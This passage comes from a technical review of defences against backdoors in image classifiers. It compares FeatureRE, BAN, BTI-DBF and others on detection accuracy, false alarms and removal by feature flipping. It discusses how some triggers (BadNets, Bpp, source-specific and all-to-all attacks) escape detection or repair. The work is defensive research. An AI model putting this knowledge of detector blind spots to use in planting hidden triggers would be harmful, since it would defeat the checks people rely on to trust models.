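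These rates don't show that the changes used the backdoor. Networks without a backdoor are usually vulnerable to targeted adversarial changes of this size too, and Abad and colleagues don't report running their search on any. They checked only that the original triggers don't work on such networks. In backdoored ResNet18 networks for CIFAR-10, a search that aimed only for the target label did about as well as theirs, succeeding 93.63% to 100% of the time, compared with 92.36% to 100% for theirs.

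As evidence that the changes use the backdoor, they report that the features move in the backdoor direction, and more so with their own search than with the plain one. But moving in that direction also raises the target label's logit, so some movement along it is likely whenever the classifier outputs the target label.

The alternatives are also specific to one image and one network, which makes them closer to adversarial examples than to ordinary triggers. Abad and colleagues say that a single alternative that works on many images would be the strongest evidence for their view, but they leave the search for one to future work.

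The visual similarity measurements compare each triggered image with the clean image, not with the image that has the original trigger. One measure, SSIM, is 1 for identical images. On CIFAR-10, the original BadNets and WaNet triggers both scored about 0.94, while the alternatives scored about 0.25 when each colour value could change by at most 8 levels. With scores this different, the alternatives can't be near-copies of those triggers, but the scores don't measure how different the two would look side by side. The scores are also puzzling, because SSIM fell only to about 0.22 when the limit was four times as high.

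If alternative triggers do use the backdoor, defenders can detect it by finding any working trigger, even if it isn't the attacker's. But training the network to ignore that trigger may leave others that work. Abad and colleagues repaired CIFAR-10 networks with two existing methods, BAN and NAD, which reduced the original triggers' success to between 8% and 21%. New alternatives still worked on 63% to 87% of images. Without the same test on networks that never had a backdoor, it isn't clear how much of that success comes from a remaining backdoor rather than ordinary vulnerability.

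### Distance from the real trigger

Different images can activate the same backdoor, so comparing features is a fairer test of a recovered trigger's fidelity than comparing pixels. In *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested several methods by measuring the distance in feature space between images with the real trigger and images with the recovered one. They also ran the images with the recovered trigger through the whole classifier and checked whether the most common output was the attacker's target label.

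For each attack, they trained ten networks with different target labels and ran every method five times on each network, for 50 trials per method. The table shows the feature distance on CIFAR-10, followed by the share of trials in which the method identified the correct target label. BTI-DBF is their own method, which first looks for the features that the network needs to classify clean images.

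| Attack | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | UNICORN | BTI-DBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 8.20 / 100% | 22.52 / 82% | 18.34 / 100% | 7.81 / 100% |
| Blend | 6.49 / 100% | 33.10 / 92% | 2.19 / 96% | 1.79 / 100% |
| WaNet | 0.41 / 16% | 0.85 / 18% | 0.50 / 86% | 0.15 / 100% |
| IAD | 0.09 / 18% | 0.13 / 22% | 0.09 / 18% | 0.03 / 100% |
| Clean-label | 0.09 / 100% | 0.24 / 88% | 0.37 / 100% | 0.09 / 100% |
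| Bpp | 11.75 / 16% | 11.79 / 16% | 12.38 / 34% | 6.38 / 98% |

FeatureRE's recovered images were further from the real ones than Neural Cleanse's for all six attacks, even though FeatureRE, unlike Neural Cleanse, searches in feature space. The same was true for all five attacks on GTSRB and all five on a subset of ImageNet. For Blend, FeatureRE's distance was about five times Neural Cleanse's, which is hard to reconcile with the pictures in the FeatureRE paper. But the Blend triggers may have differed. Xu and colleagues used faint random noise, and the FeatureRE paper doesn't describe its pattern.

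Xu and colleagues gave every method 5% of the training set, which is 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. FeatureRE normally uses 100, so a shortage of clean images can't easily explain its poor results. They ran FeatureRE with its default settings, but they were testing it as a rival to their own method, and more careful tuning might have narrowed the gap.

The distances are only comparable within a row, because each network has its own scale of activations. The paper also doesn't report how far clean images are from images with the real trigger, so the distances have no baseline. A plot for IAD shows FeatureRE's recovered images well away from the real ones, although their distance of 0.13 looks small. Neural Cleanse had an even smaller distance for IAD but found the right label in only 18% of trials. Xu and colleagues point out such cases but don't explain them. One possible reason is that the real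 trigger barely changes the features in these networks, so even unaltered images would have a small distance.

FeatureRE got the label right in 16% to 22% of trials for WaNet, IAD and Bpp, compared with the 10% expected from guessing among ten labels. So in most trials, its altered images didn't work as the attacker's trigger. Either the search chose the wrong label, or it chose the right one but produced images that didn't receive it. A loss on $M(F(x))$ should prevent the second failure.

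That loss is probably not the whole explanation, though. UNICORN uses it and did much better than FeatureRE on WaNet, but found the right label in only 18% of trials for IAD. BTI-DBF trains its image generator without a loss on the target label, yet it found the right label in at least 94% of trials for every attack and dataset. Xu and colleagues instead blame the fixed form that earlier methods assume for the trigger, such as a mask and a pattern, which may not describe the real backdoor features well.

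## How well detection works

A detector's basic task is to decide whether a network has a backdoor, regardless of how accurately it recovers the trigger. Researchers test a detector by training networks with and without backdoors and counting how many it classifies correctly.

### The 2022 evaluation

For each of four attacks, Wang and colleagues tested FeatureRE on 20 backdoored and 20 clean ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. For the WaNet attack, they also tested it on ten backdoored and ten clean networks for each of two other datasets, GTSRB and MNIST (handwritten digits). The detector had ten clean images per class.

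The experiments compared FeatureRE with four earlier methods. ABS stimulates individual neurons and looks for any that push every image towards the same label. DeepInspect trains a generator network to produce triggers, and TABOR adds more penalties to the Neural Cleanse objective. The fourth, K-arm, is the source of FeatureRE's scheduler.

Most of the detection methods performed similarly on BadNets. K-arm classified 100% of the networks correctly, FeatureRE 98%, and ABS and DeepInspect 95%. Guessing would give 50% in every row of this table. The methods differed more on triggers that depend on the image.

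| Dataset and attack | ABS | DeepInspect | TABOR | K-arm | FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, WaNet | 75% | 70% | 55% | 75% | 90% |
| GTSRB, WaNet | 75% | 70% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10, Filter | 83% | 60% | 53% | 50% | 93% |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 78% | 73% | 50% | 73% | 93% |
| CIFAR-10, IAD | 58% | 55% | 50% | 55% | 95% |

FeatureRE's accuracy averaged 93% over the six settings, including BadNets, which was 17 points higher than ABS, 23 higher than DeepInspect and K-arm, and 35 higher than TABOR. It detected 92 of 100 backdoors and gave five false alarms on 100 clean networks. Each of the four CIFAR-10 settings had one false alarm, and if the same 20 clean networks were used for every attack, a single network may have caused all four.

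All four competing methods look for a fixed pattern of pixels. The comparison is therefore good evidence that searching among features helps with filters, warps and IAD, but it doesn't include other methods that search among features.

Wang and colleagues also compared FeatureRE with two methods that learn to recognise backdoored networks from examples. The first, ULP, found 1 of 20 WaNet backdoors, while FeatureRE found 17 with no false alarms. The second, a meta-classifier, reached 80% accuracy on a different architecture, compared with 95% for FeatureRE.

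### Weaker results on two attacks

Smaller tests covered four more attacks. On CIFAR-10, with ten backdoored and ten clean networks per attack, detection accuracy was 95% for SIG, 90% for all-to-all targeting and 85% for the clean-label attack. On the 200-class ImageNet subset, with only five networks of each kind, accuracy was 90% for ISSBA.

A single network changes these figures by 5 or 10 points, so the clean-label result alone would be weak evidence. But the same pattern appeared in a test on five architectures. Averaged over the five, detection accuracy was 97% for BadNets and 92% or 93% for Filter, WaNet, IAD and SIG, but 85% for all-to-all targeting and 84% for the clean-label attack. Accuracy was also lowest for those two attacks, at 80%, on a larger network trained on ImageNette, a small set of full-size photographs.

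Wang and colleagues suspect that the clean-label attack mixes backdoor features with ordinary ones, and they attribute its lower ASR (86.94%, compared with 100% for BadNets) to this mixing. The lower ASR could also mean that the networks learned the trigger poorly. The all-to-all result is less surprising, since under that rule the trigger doesn't send every image to the same label.

Detection accuracy depended less on the search settings than on the type of attack. When Wang and colleagues varied the search's three limits on IAD networks, detection accuracy never fell below 90%.

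### The test in the BAN paper

Xu and colleagues compared FeatureRE with their own method, BAN, in 2024. (A different Xu led the BTI-DBF paper.) BAN makes small changes to a network's weights that increase its errors on clean images, then checks whether the errors concentrate on one label, as they tend to in a backdoored network.

The evaluation of FeatureRE used 360 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Each of three architectures had 20 clean networks and 20 networks backdoored by each of five attacks. The table shows how many networks in each group of 20 were flagged by FeatureRE. The first row covers the clean networks, so every flag there is a false alarm.

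| Networks | ResNet18 | VGG16 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| BadNets | 14 | 13 | 19 |
| Blend | 20 | 16 | 12 |
| WaNet | 15 | 12 | 20 |
| IAD | 15 | 8 | 14 |
| Bpp | 12 | 5 | 16 |

FeatureRE averaged 72.5%, compared with 93% in its original 2022 paper by Wang and colleagues. On ResNet18 it found 14 of 20 BadNets backdoors, compared with 20 of 20 in that paper. It detected 60%, 25% and 80% of Bpp backdoors on the three architectures, but that paper didn't test Bpp.

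The two averages aren't directly comparable, however. In the 2022 evaluation, half the networks in every test were clean. Xu and colleagues average 18 rows, only three of which are for clean networks, so false alarms lower a method's average less. The last column below gives backdoored and clean networks equal weight.

| Method | Backdoors found (of 300) | False alarms (of 60) | Published average | Equal weight |
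|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 153 | 0 | 59.2% | 75.5% |
| Neural Cleanse | 158 | 0 | 60.6% | 76.3% |
| FeatureRE | 211 | 10 | 72.5% | 76.8% |
| UNICORN | 243 | 20 | 78.6% | 73.8% |
| BTI-DBF (modified) | 260 | 9 | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| BAN | 290 | 0 | 97.2% | 98.3% |

FeatureRE's accuracy is 76.8% on the fairer measure. This is a large drop from 93%, though somewhat smaller than the drop in the published averages. FeatureRE leads Neural Cleanse by 12 points in the published averages, but by almost nothing on the fairer measure.

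The two methods found similar numbers of backdoors overall but did better on different attacks. Neural Cleanse found none of the 60 IAD backdoors, while FeatureRE found 37. For BadNets and Blend, whose triggers are fixed, Neural Cleanse found 115 of 120 and FeatureRE found 94. In this test, searching among features helped with IAD but made the detector worse at finding the simplest triggers. Xu and colleagues attribute the worse result to weak backdoor features in BadNets networks.

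False alarms matter more when backdoors are rare. Suppose a website hosts 10,000 networks, 100 of which have backdoors. At the rates from the 2022 evaluation, FeatureRE would flag 92 backdoored networks and 495 clean ones, so about one flag in six would be correct. At the rates Xu and colleagues measured, it would flag 70 backdoored networks and 1,650 clean ones, so about one flag in 25 would be correct.

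### How uncertain 14 of 20 is

With only 20 networks per attack, chance has a large effect. A simple 95% interval for the detection rate behind 14 successes in 20 is

$$0.70 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.70\times 0.30}{20}} \approx 0.70 \pm 0.20,$$

or about 50% to 90%. The same formula gives an interval of zero width for 20 of 20, which is clearly wrong. A more sensible check is to ask how low the true rate could be. A method that finds 86% of backdoors would still find 20 out of 20 about one time in 20, since $0.86^{20}\approx 0.05$.

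The two BadNets results could therefore be closer than they look, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. If both sets of networks were equally hard and the six misses fell at random among the 40 networks, all six would land in the same set only about 2% of the time.

The differences for WaNet (18 compared with 15) and IAD (19 compared with 15) could each easily be due to chance, but both are in the same direction. Over the three attacks that both groups tested on ResNet18, FeatureRE found 57 of 60 backdoors in its authors' test and 44 of 60 in the later test, a difference of 22 percentage points (95% interval about 9 to 34).

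The calculation treats the networks as independent samples from each group's training method. It shows that the two groups' results really differ, but not whether the networks, the settings or the software caused the difference.

The false alarms on ResNet18, by contrast, are no evidence of a difference. Two of 20 is hardly distinguishable from one of 20.

### What could explain the gap

The choice of architecture can't explain much of the difference between the two groups' results. The BadNets gap appears with ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, which both groups used. In the later test, FeatureRE did worst on VGG16, where it found 54 of 100 backdoors, but Wang and colleagues had reported 90% accuracy on VGG16 for both WaNet and IAD. FeatureRE found the most backdoors, 81 of 100, on DenseNet121, which they hadn't tested, but it also raised the most false alarms there.

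For BadNets, the FeatureRE and BAN papers both used a 3×3 patch and poisoned 5% of the training data. The attacks were about equally strong, with an attack success rate of 99.98% in the FeatureRE paper and 99.41% for one network in the BAN paper. Smaller differences in the patch or in training could still matter.

Attack settings can greatly affect how well related methods detect backdoors. In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) trained networks with the lowest poisoning rate that still gave a high attack success rate, which was 0.1% for BadNets on CIFAR-10. UNICORN, which comes from largely the same team as FeatureRE, then detected 54% of backdoors, compared with 95% in its own paper at a poisoning rate of 5%. BTI-DBF's detection rate fell from 100% to 72%. These figures count a detection as correct only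 if the method also identifies the right target label.

Yang and colleagues didn't test FeatureRE, but a low poisoning rate probably affects it, because an attacker who poisons less data leaves a weaker trace for any of these searches to find. The poisoning rate can't explain why the two FeatureRE evaluations gave different results on BadNets, though, since both used the same rate for that attack.

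Xu and colleagues gave FeatureRE 1% of the training set as clean images, or 500 for CIFAR-10. That is five times as many as Wang and colleagues used, so a shortage of clean images is not the reason either.

**The search settings** are a more likely cause. Xu and colleagues first tried the default settings from the 2022 FeatureRE paper and found that they failed even on BadNets. They then relaxed the limits to 0.2 for the image change, 1.2 for the feature spread and 6% for the mask. The new spread limit was almost five times the paper's value, but only slightly above the default in the released code.

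Settings that found every BadNets backdoor in one group's networks failed on another group's. One possible reason is that the activations differ in scale, which affects how strict the spread limit is. Training choices such as the learning rate and the weight penalty can change that scale. If this is the cause, a defender with a network of unknown origin has no reliable way to set the limit.

Relaxing the limits may also have caused some of the ten false alarms, since looser limits produced more of them in the 2022 tests. Xu and colleagues don't describe a systematic search for the best settings, so more tuning might have improved FeatureRE's results. But a defender can't tune the method on the suspect network, because they don't know whether it has a backdoor.

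Both evaluations come from researchers promoting their own method, and each ranks that method first. Researchers know their own method best and tend to notice when it is misconfigured, but they may run a rival's code only until it seems to work.

A method's results can change a lot when a rival group runs it, as happened with BTI-DBF. The paper that introduced it reported detecting every BadNets, Blend and WaNet backdoor on CIFAR-10. When Xu and colleagues ran the original version on ResNet18, it detected 5 of 20 BadNets backdoors, none of 20 Blend backdoors and 7 of 20 WaNet backdoors. They traced the failure to a missing limit on the mask, and after they added one, it detected 18, 20 and 18 respectively. When Yang and colleagues ran BTI-DBF, it flagged every network as backdoored, including the clean ones, until they added a threshold.

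Xu and colleagues did repair BTI-DBF before comparing it with BAN, and they changed UNICORN's settings after the defaults flagged every clean network. Their test probably shows better than the original test what a defender without inside knowledge of FeatureRE should expect, but it is weaker evidence of the best results FeatureRE can achieve.

FeatureRE did even worse on WaNet and IAD in the BTI-DBF paper's test, where it identified the attacker's label in 18% of WaNet trials and 22% of IAD trials. But Xu and colleagues use a looser criterion, counting any flag on a backdoored network as a success, so their 75% for those attacks on ResNet18 may include cases where the method flagged the wrong label.

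### Run times

Xu and colleagues found that FeatureRE took 297.74 seconds on a ResNet18 network for CIFAR-10, less than the 530.8 seconds reported in the original paper. BAN took 55.95 seconds because it doesn't search each label separately. On DenseNet121, FeatureRE took 6,053.62 seconds (about an hour and 40 minutes) and BAN took 134.10.

The two groups disagree most about large datasets. Xu and colleagues report that FeatureRE needed more than two hours for a single class of a 200-class ImageNet subset, and estimate that a whole network would take more than 400 hours. Wang and colleagues had reported about two and a half hours for all 200 classes. The scheduler seems the most likely cause of the difference. Because FeatureRE took so long, Xu and colleagues left it out of their tests on larger datasets.

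### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Contests remove one source of bias, because the entrants don't choose the test networks. *No Trust Issues Here* (2025) describes one in which teams had to identify backdoored networks in a private test set covering several datasets and attacks. The winners reached 79% accuracy and the tenth-placed team 65%, well below what most detection papers report for their own methods. The contest allowed one minute per network on a single GPU, which probably ruled out slower, more thorough methods. At the speeds above, FeatureRE wouldn't have finished in time.

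*Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, May 2026) reports the newest broad benchmark with FeatureRE among its baselines. The benchmark contains more than 5,000 backdoored networks, covering four datasets, 12 architectures, 20 kinds of trigger, and both all-to-one and all-to-all targeting. Some of the backdoors came from poisoned data or a manipulated training process, and others from direct changes to the bits that store a network's weights.

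The methods that need clean images, including FeatureRE, each detected less than 45.33% of the backdoors. Even with a wide margin for error in the setup, this is far below the 92% that FeatureRE achieved in 2022. The benchmark is also much more varied, so a method based on one geometric assumption has more chances to fail.

Yu and colleagues' own method, DFBScanner, detected 97.17% of the backdoors and flagged 0.95% of clean networks. It looks only at the weights and biases of the final layer, which is why it takes about a millisecond per network. The idea comes from how training changes that layer. For a triggered image with features $f(\hat x)$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the target label's weights is

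$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_t} = (p_t - 1)\,f(\hat x),$$

where $p_t$ is the probability the network gives the target label. As long as $p_t$ is below 1, gradient descent adds a multiple of the triggered features to those weights. After many such steps, the target label's weights may look different from those of the other labels.

The difference doesn't always take the same form. In one ResNet18 network with a Blend backdoor, Yu and colleagues found an ordinary average weight for the target label but an unusually large bias. DFBScanner therefore combines several statistics, which they chose by how well each detected backdoors in different scenarios. If the networks used for that choice resembled those in the benchmark, DFBScanner would have an advantage over baselines with fixed settings. As with BAN, researchers without a detector of their own in the comparison still need to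 confirm DFBScanner's lead.

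## Removing a backdoor by changing its features

A defender who has found a mask can also use it to disable the backdoor. Wang and colleagues reverse the sign of every feature in the mask and leave the others as they are:

$$\mathrm{Flip}(a)_i = \begin{cases} -a_i & \text{if } m_i = 1,\\ \phantom{-}a_i & \text{if } m_i = 0,\end{cases} \qquad M'(x) = B(\mathrm{Flip}(A(x))).$$

The repaired network $M'$ applies this step to every input, since the defender doesn't know which images have the trigger.

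The idea comes from AI-Lancet, a 2021 method for repairing networks. According to *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (2024), AI-Lancet takes a misclassified image, removes the area that causes the error, and compares the features of the two versions to locate the neurons responsible. It then reverses the neurons' signs or fine-tunes them. Reversing the signs needs no training data, but finding the neurons requires an image with the trigger. FeatureRE instead uses its mask to find the neurons.

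### The flip on a small activation vector

The earlier head has the logits $s_{\text{target}} = a_1 + 3a_4$ and $s_{\text{other}} = 2a_2$. For a triggered image with the activations $(0.4, 0.9, 0.2, 1)$, these are 3.4 and 1.8, so the head predicts the target label. If the mask selects only $a_4$, the flip changes the activations to $(0.4, 0.9, 0.2, -1)$. The target logit falls to $-2.6$ and the other stays at 1.8, so the head predicts the correct label.

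On a clean image with $a_4 = 0$, the flip changes nothing. But the repaired network can misclassify clean images of the target class that have a small positive $a_4$. With $a_1 = 0.9$, $a_2 = 0.2$ and $a_4 = 0.1$, the target logit drops from 1.2 to 0.6, which stays above the competing logit of 0.4. If $a_4$ is 0.3 instead, the target logit drops from 1.8 to 0, and the network misclassifies the image.

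The repair needs no retraining because it only adds a step between $A$ and $B$, and the search for the mask doesn't change the classifier's weights either.

RUSSS's code uses the soft mask directly and computes $(1-m_i)a_i - m_i a_i$, which equals $(1-2m_i)a_i$. An entry near 1 reverses the feature's sign, an entry of 0.5 sets the feature to zero, and an entry of 0.05 shrinks it by 10%. The effect of flipping therefore depends heavily on how the search spreads the mask. A mask with 0.05 in all 8,192 places is within the 5% limit, but flipping with it multiplies every feature by 0.9. In ResNet18's linear head, this shrinks all the logits by the same factor, apart from the biases, so hardly any prediction would change.

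### Why removal is a stricter test than detection

A detector can classify a model correctly even if its search found something other than the backdoor. Removing the backdoor tests whether the search found the right features, and researchers measure removal with the attacker's own trigger. If the masked features carry the backdoor and little else, changing them should remove the backdoor without reducing clean accuracy. A high attack success rate (ASR) after the repair means that the remaining features still activate the backdoor, and a drop in clean accuracy means that the mask includes ordinary features.

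For a linear head, one can work out how much of the backdoor the mask has to contain. Take a triggered image and let $D$ be the target label's lead over the correct label. Split it into $D_m$, the part that comes from the masked features, and $D_r$, the rest. The flip changes the lead from

$$D_r + D_m \quad\text{to}\quad D_r - D_m,$$

so the target label loses its lead once $D_m$ exceeds $D_r$. A random 5% of the features would contribute about 5% of the lead, and flipping them would leave about 90% of it. A mask of that size that ends the backdoor must therefore hold far more than its share of the trigger's effect. It need not hold all of it, however. Setting the features to zero, which the code also offers as an option, would leave a lead of $D_r$ and so require a more complete mask.

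The test also doesn't show whether a trigger gives any feature a constant value. The trigger that adds 2.5 to $a_1$ has no constant feature, but flipping $a_1$ would still disable it and make the classifier somewhat worse on clean images. Removal tests whether a few features carry the backdoor, which is only part of FeatureRE's assumption.

### The original results

Wang and colleagues compared the flip with two methods that retrain the classifier. NAD fine-tunes a copy of the network on clean images, then trains the original to match the copy's intermediate activations. I-BAU searches for perturbations that cause errors and trains the network to resist them. Every method used ten clean images per class. The table lists the ASR, then clean accuracy.

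| Dataset and attack | No repair | NAD | I-BAU | FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, WaNet | 94.52% / 99.22% | 48.21% / 65.87% | 0.22% / 94.87% | 0.63% / 99.20% |
| GTSRB, WaNet | 99.70% / 99.02% | 62.76% / 70.35% | 0.86% / 91.74% | 0.00% / 98.42% |
| CIFAR-10, Filter | 98.98% / 91.30% | 28.23% / 81.66% | 18.22% / 87.45% | 0.29% / 91.26% |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 98.17% / 91.84% | 27.52% / 83.60% | 6.84% / 87.52% | 0.04% / 91.79% |
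| CIFAR-10, IAD | 92.44% / 91.62% | 34.00% / 84.03% | 10.33% / 86.88% | 0.38% / 91.43% |

They report that the flip reduced the average attack success rate from 96.76% to 0.26%, while NAD reduced it to 40.14% and I-BAU to 7.29%. Average clean accuracy fell by 0.2 points with the flip, 17.5 with NAD and 4.9 with I-BAU.

Clean accuracy matters as much as the ASR here, because a repair that stopped the network from ever giving the target label would also bring the ASR to zero. On CIFAR-10, such a repair would lower clean accuracy by about nine points, since a tenth of the images belong to that class. The flip lowered it by at most 0.19 points, so it didn't work by suppressing the whole class.

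The comparison with NAD and I-BAU is less convincing because retraining a whole network on 100 images easily damages it, while the flip has no weights to overfit. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues described earlier, NAD reduced the ASR to under 20% for Filter, WaNet and IAD, so the small number of images probably explains part of its poor result here.

An appendix covers three more attacks on CIFAR-10. The ASR fell from 99.09% to 1.22% for SIG, from 86.94% to 2.62% for the clean-label attack and from 92.02% to 1.15% for label-specific targeting. Clean accuracy fell by at most 0.8 points. The appendix also refers to removal results for BadNets, but the table it cites has none. The label-specific attack uses a patch, so it is the paper's closest test of removing a simple BadNets backdoor.

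The best evidence for the geometry comes from varying the mask limit on WaNet networks:

| Mask limit | Features (of 8,192) | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82 | 91.92% | 57.75% |
| 2% | 164 | 91.87% | 0.50% |
| 3% | 246 | 91.85% | 0.06% |
| 5% | 410 | 91.79% | 0.04% |
| 6% | 492 | 91.65% | 0.00% |
| 7% | 573 | 90.08% | 0.00% |

At 1%, more than half of the triggered images still got the target label, but at 2% almost none did. This sharp drop is consistent with $D_m$ overtaking $D_r$ on most images between the two settings. Clean accuracy hardly changed up to 6%, then fell by 1.6 points at 7%, probably because the mask had begun to include ordinary features. For WaNet, then, a range of mask sizes removes the backdoor with little loss of clean accuracy.

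The other settings made little difference. Varying the limits on image change and feature spread left the ASR between 0.02% and 0.08%. The ASR was 0.08% with only five clean images per class, which is too few for reliable detection.

### The same repair in the BAN paper

Xu and colleagues tested FeatureRE's repair on ResNet18 networks for CIFAR-10 and compared it with the repairs from the BTI-DBF and BAN papers, which both retrain the network. They also tested plain fine-tuning, which is 25 more epochs of ordinary training on clean images amounting to 5% of the training set. The table gives the ASR after each repair.

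| Attack | No repair | Fine-tuning | FeatureRE | BTI-DBF | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.41% | 87.81% | 99.79% | 13.12% | 1.97% |
| Blend | 100.00% | 99.99% | 39.28% | 100.00% | 4.10% |
| WaNet | 99.37% | 1.10% | 0.03% | 4.89% | 0.91% |
| IAD | 97.88% | 0.46% | 0.0% | 1.59% | 1.48% |
| Bpp | 99.93% | 4.46% | 98.13% | 2.73% | 2.58% |
| Average clean accuracy | 93.80% | 93.40% | 93.39% | 90.71% | 92.43% |

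The flip removed WaNet and IAD completely and Blend partly, but it barely affected Bpp and had no effect on BadNets. This is consistent with the original tables, because WaNet and IAD are the only attacks in both sets of single-target tests, and both groups found that the flip removes them. On these two attacks, the rival group's tests supported the original removal results better than the original detection results.

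However, WaNet and IAD are also easy to remove with plain fine-tuning, which reduced both to about 1% or less without a mask or any assumption about geometry. The flip is still informative here, because changing a random 5% of the features should have left the backdoors working. But a defender with 2,500 clean images wouldn't need it, and fine-tuning worked on Bpp, where the flip failed.

The failures count less against the flip if the search used poor settings. Xu and colleagues say that they used FeatureRE's default settings for the removal test, although those settings had failed even on BadNets in their detection test. If they did use the defaults, the search may not have found a usable mask for BadNets, and flipping the features in a useless mask would barely change clean accuracy or the ASR. Both did change little in the removal test. Clean accuracy went from 93.37% to 93.15% for BadNets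 and from 94.29% to 94.21% for Bpp.

With Blend, by contrast, the flip lowered the ASR by about 61 points and clean accuracy by 1.4, so it clearly changed features that affect the classifier's predictions. This mask seems to have included some ordinary features and missed some of the backdoor's.

Weak backdoor features can't fully explain the removal results, because Bpp had the strongest backdoor features of the five attacks that Xu and colleagues measured. They attribute the poor detection of BadNets to weak features.

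### All-to-all backdoors

The BAN paper's other removal test used all-to-all versions of WaNet, IAD and Bpp, in which the trigger makes the model classify images of class $y$ as class $y+1$. FeatureRE lowered the average ASR only from 89.05% to 89.01%, while fine-tuning lowered it to 7.78% and BAN to 1.21%.

Xu and colleagues ran FeatureRE with label 0 as the only target because, they say, it is designed for all-to-one attacks. But the published algorithm searches every pair of source and target classes, and Wang and colleagues report an ASR of 1.15% after repairing their label-specific backdoor. In the all-to-all attack on CIFAR-10, only triggered images of the last class go to label 0, so even a perfect repair for that label would have fixed about a tenth of the triggered images and left an average ASR of about 80%. The test therefore can't show that FeatureRE fails on all-to-all backdoors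 when it searches every pair.

The result is still poor, because the ASR didn't fall by even that tenth. A likely reason is that the search was for features that send images of every class to label 0, and there is no reason to expect an all-to-all backdoor to contain any.

In their reply, Wang and colleagues also don't explain how to combine the ten masks that a search over pairs can return for an all-to-all backdoor. Flipping ten non-overlapping masks of 5% each would reverse half of all features, and flipping a single mask of 7% already reduced clean accuracy on WaNet. Since their label-specific repair lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points, the masks must have overlapped heavily or the repair used only some of them. The example repair command from RUSSS takes a single target label, so a researcher who follows it would run much the same test as the one in the BAN paper.

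### Sufficient features and the backdoor's features

FeatureRE searches only until it finds features that are enough to produce the target label. Removing the backdoor requires changing the features that the real trigger depends on, and a network can have more of those than the search finds.

Suppose the head is

$$s_{\text{target}} = a_1 + 3a_4 + 3a_5 + 3a_6, \qquad s_{\text{other}} = 2a_2,$$

and the trigger sets $a_4$, $a_5$ and $a_6$ to 1. Stamping $a_4 = 1$ alone makes the target logit at least 3, so a mask with only this feature passes the search's success test. Once stamping works reliably, the classification loss is close to zero and gives the search little reason to add the other two. But flipping $a_4$ on a triggered image gives a target logit of $a_1 - 3 + 3 + 3$, which is still at least 3, and the backdoor works on every image. A network with this structure would be flagged correctly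 and not repaired at all.

The results for WaNet and IAD imply that their masks captured a large part of the features the real trigger uses. The BadNets and Bpp masks may have captured enough features to produce the target label but not all those the real trigger uses, or the search may have failed outright. Xu and colleagues don't report whether stamping with these masks produced the target label, which would help distinguish the two explanations.

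Another possibility is that the last convolutional layer is the wrong place to repair some backdoors. Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026), in *Kill it with FIRE*, tested this with known triggers. They measured the average shift in the features that the trigger causes, over 100 pairs of clean and triggered images, and subtracted it from the features of other triggered images. They repeated this at five depths of a network similar to ResNet18 and counted how often the repaired network gave the correct label, a stricter measure than the ASR. These are the results for CIFAR-10:

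| Attack | First layer | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 (last) | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.12% | 91.66% | 91.63% | 91.33% | 78.64% | 91.84% |
| Blend | 92.97% | 90.18% | 78.83% | 67.64% | 50.55% | 93.57% |
| WaNet | 13.33% | 7.30% | 89.69% | 87.42% | 59.96% | 91.19% |
| IAD | 2.66% | 4.24% | 8.84% | 22.36% | 88.13% | 91.28% |
| Bpp | 0.72% | 82.71% | 85.70% | 84.34% | 66.62% | 90.99% |

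The best place to split the network for repair depends on the attack. Splitting after the last block, FeatureRE's default, worked best only for IAD. Ahlers and colleagues suggest that repair works best at the earliest depth where the trigger causes a stable shift, before later layers discard image content.

However, the choice of the last layer doesn't explain why the flip barely affected the BadNets and Bpp backdoors. Subtracting the shift at that layer still restored the correct label for 79% and 67% of triggered images, respectively. These were different networks, and the shift can involve every feature, not just a selected few, but the result suggests that the backdoors could have been weakened at that layer and that FeatureRE's mask failed to capture them.

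The WaNet row is also a reason for caution about the flip's success, because subtracting the exact average shift after the last block restored the correct label for only 60% of the images. Neither removal test of FeatureRE reports accuracy on triggered images after the repair, so even with an ASR of 0.03%, many images may have gone from the target label to another wrong one.

A defender can't easily tell whether a repair has worked, because measuring the ASR requires the real trigger. Testing the repaired network on images from $F$ is an unreliable substitute, because the search fitted the mask to the features of those same images. The flip could stop $F$ from working while the attacker's trigger still works.

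## Triggers that do not fit the assumed geometry

FeatureRE assumes that triggered images share fixed values on a few features, and that those values determine the label regardless of the other features. Its search also requires the backdoor to appear in individual features at the last convolutional layer, and those features must be distinguishable from ordinary features of the target class. A trigger can violate any one of these assumptions while meeting the others.

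### Triggers that work on some classes only

A source-specific trigger changes the label only for images of certain classes, so the label depends on what the image shows as well as on the backdoor features. SSDT, one such attack, also uses a pattern that varies from image to image.

Which of FeatureRE's conditions fails depends on where the network combines the trigger with the class. Suppose the head has three logits,

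$$s_{\text{target}} = 1.5\,a_4, \qquad s_{\text{source}} = a_2, \qquad s_{\text{third}} = 2a_3,$$

where $a_2$ is 1 on images of the source class, $a_3$ is 1 on images of a third class, and both are otherwise 0. The trigger sets $a_4$ to 1. On a source image, the target label wins by 1.5 to 1. On an image of the third class, it loses by 1.5 to 2. All triggered images land on $a_4 = 1$, so the landing condition holds, but the label condition fails.

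The network could instead combine the trigger and the source class's content before the cut, so that $a_4$ is active only when an image has both. If $a_4$ has a large enough weight in the head, setting $a_4 = 1$ now produces the target label for any image, so the label condition holds. But adding the trigger to an image of the third class leaves $a_4$ at 0, so the landing condition fails.

In both cases, a search that uses only images of the source class can still succeed. The published FeatureRE algorithm does this, running one search per pair of classes. A search that mixes images of all classes would fail even if it recovered the trigger perfectly. With one source class in CIFAR-10, the trigger flips only about 11% of the images outside the target class, and FeatureRE requires 80%.

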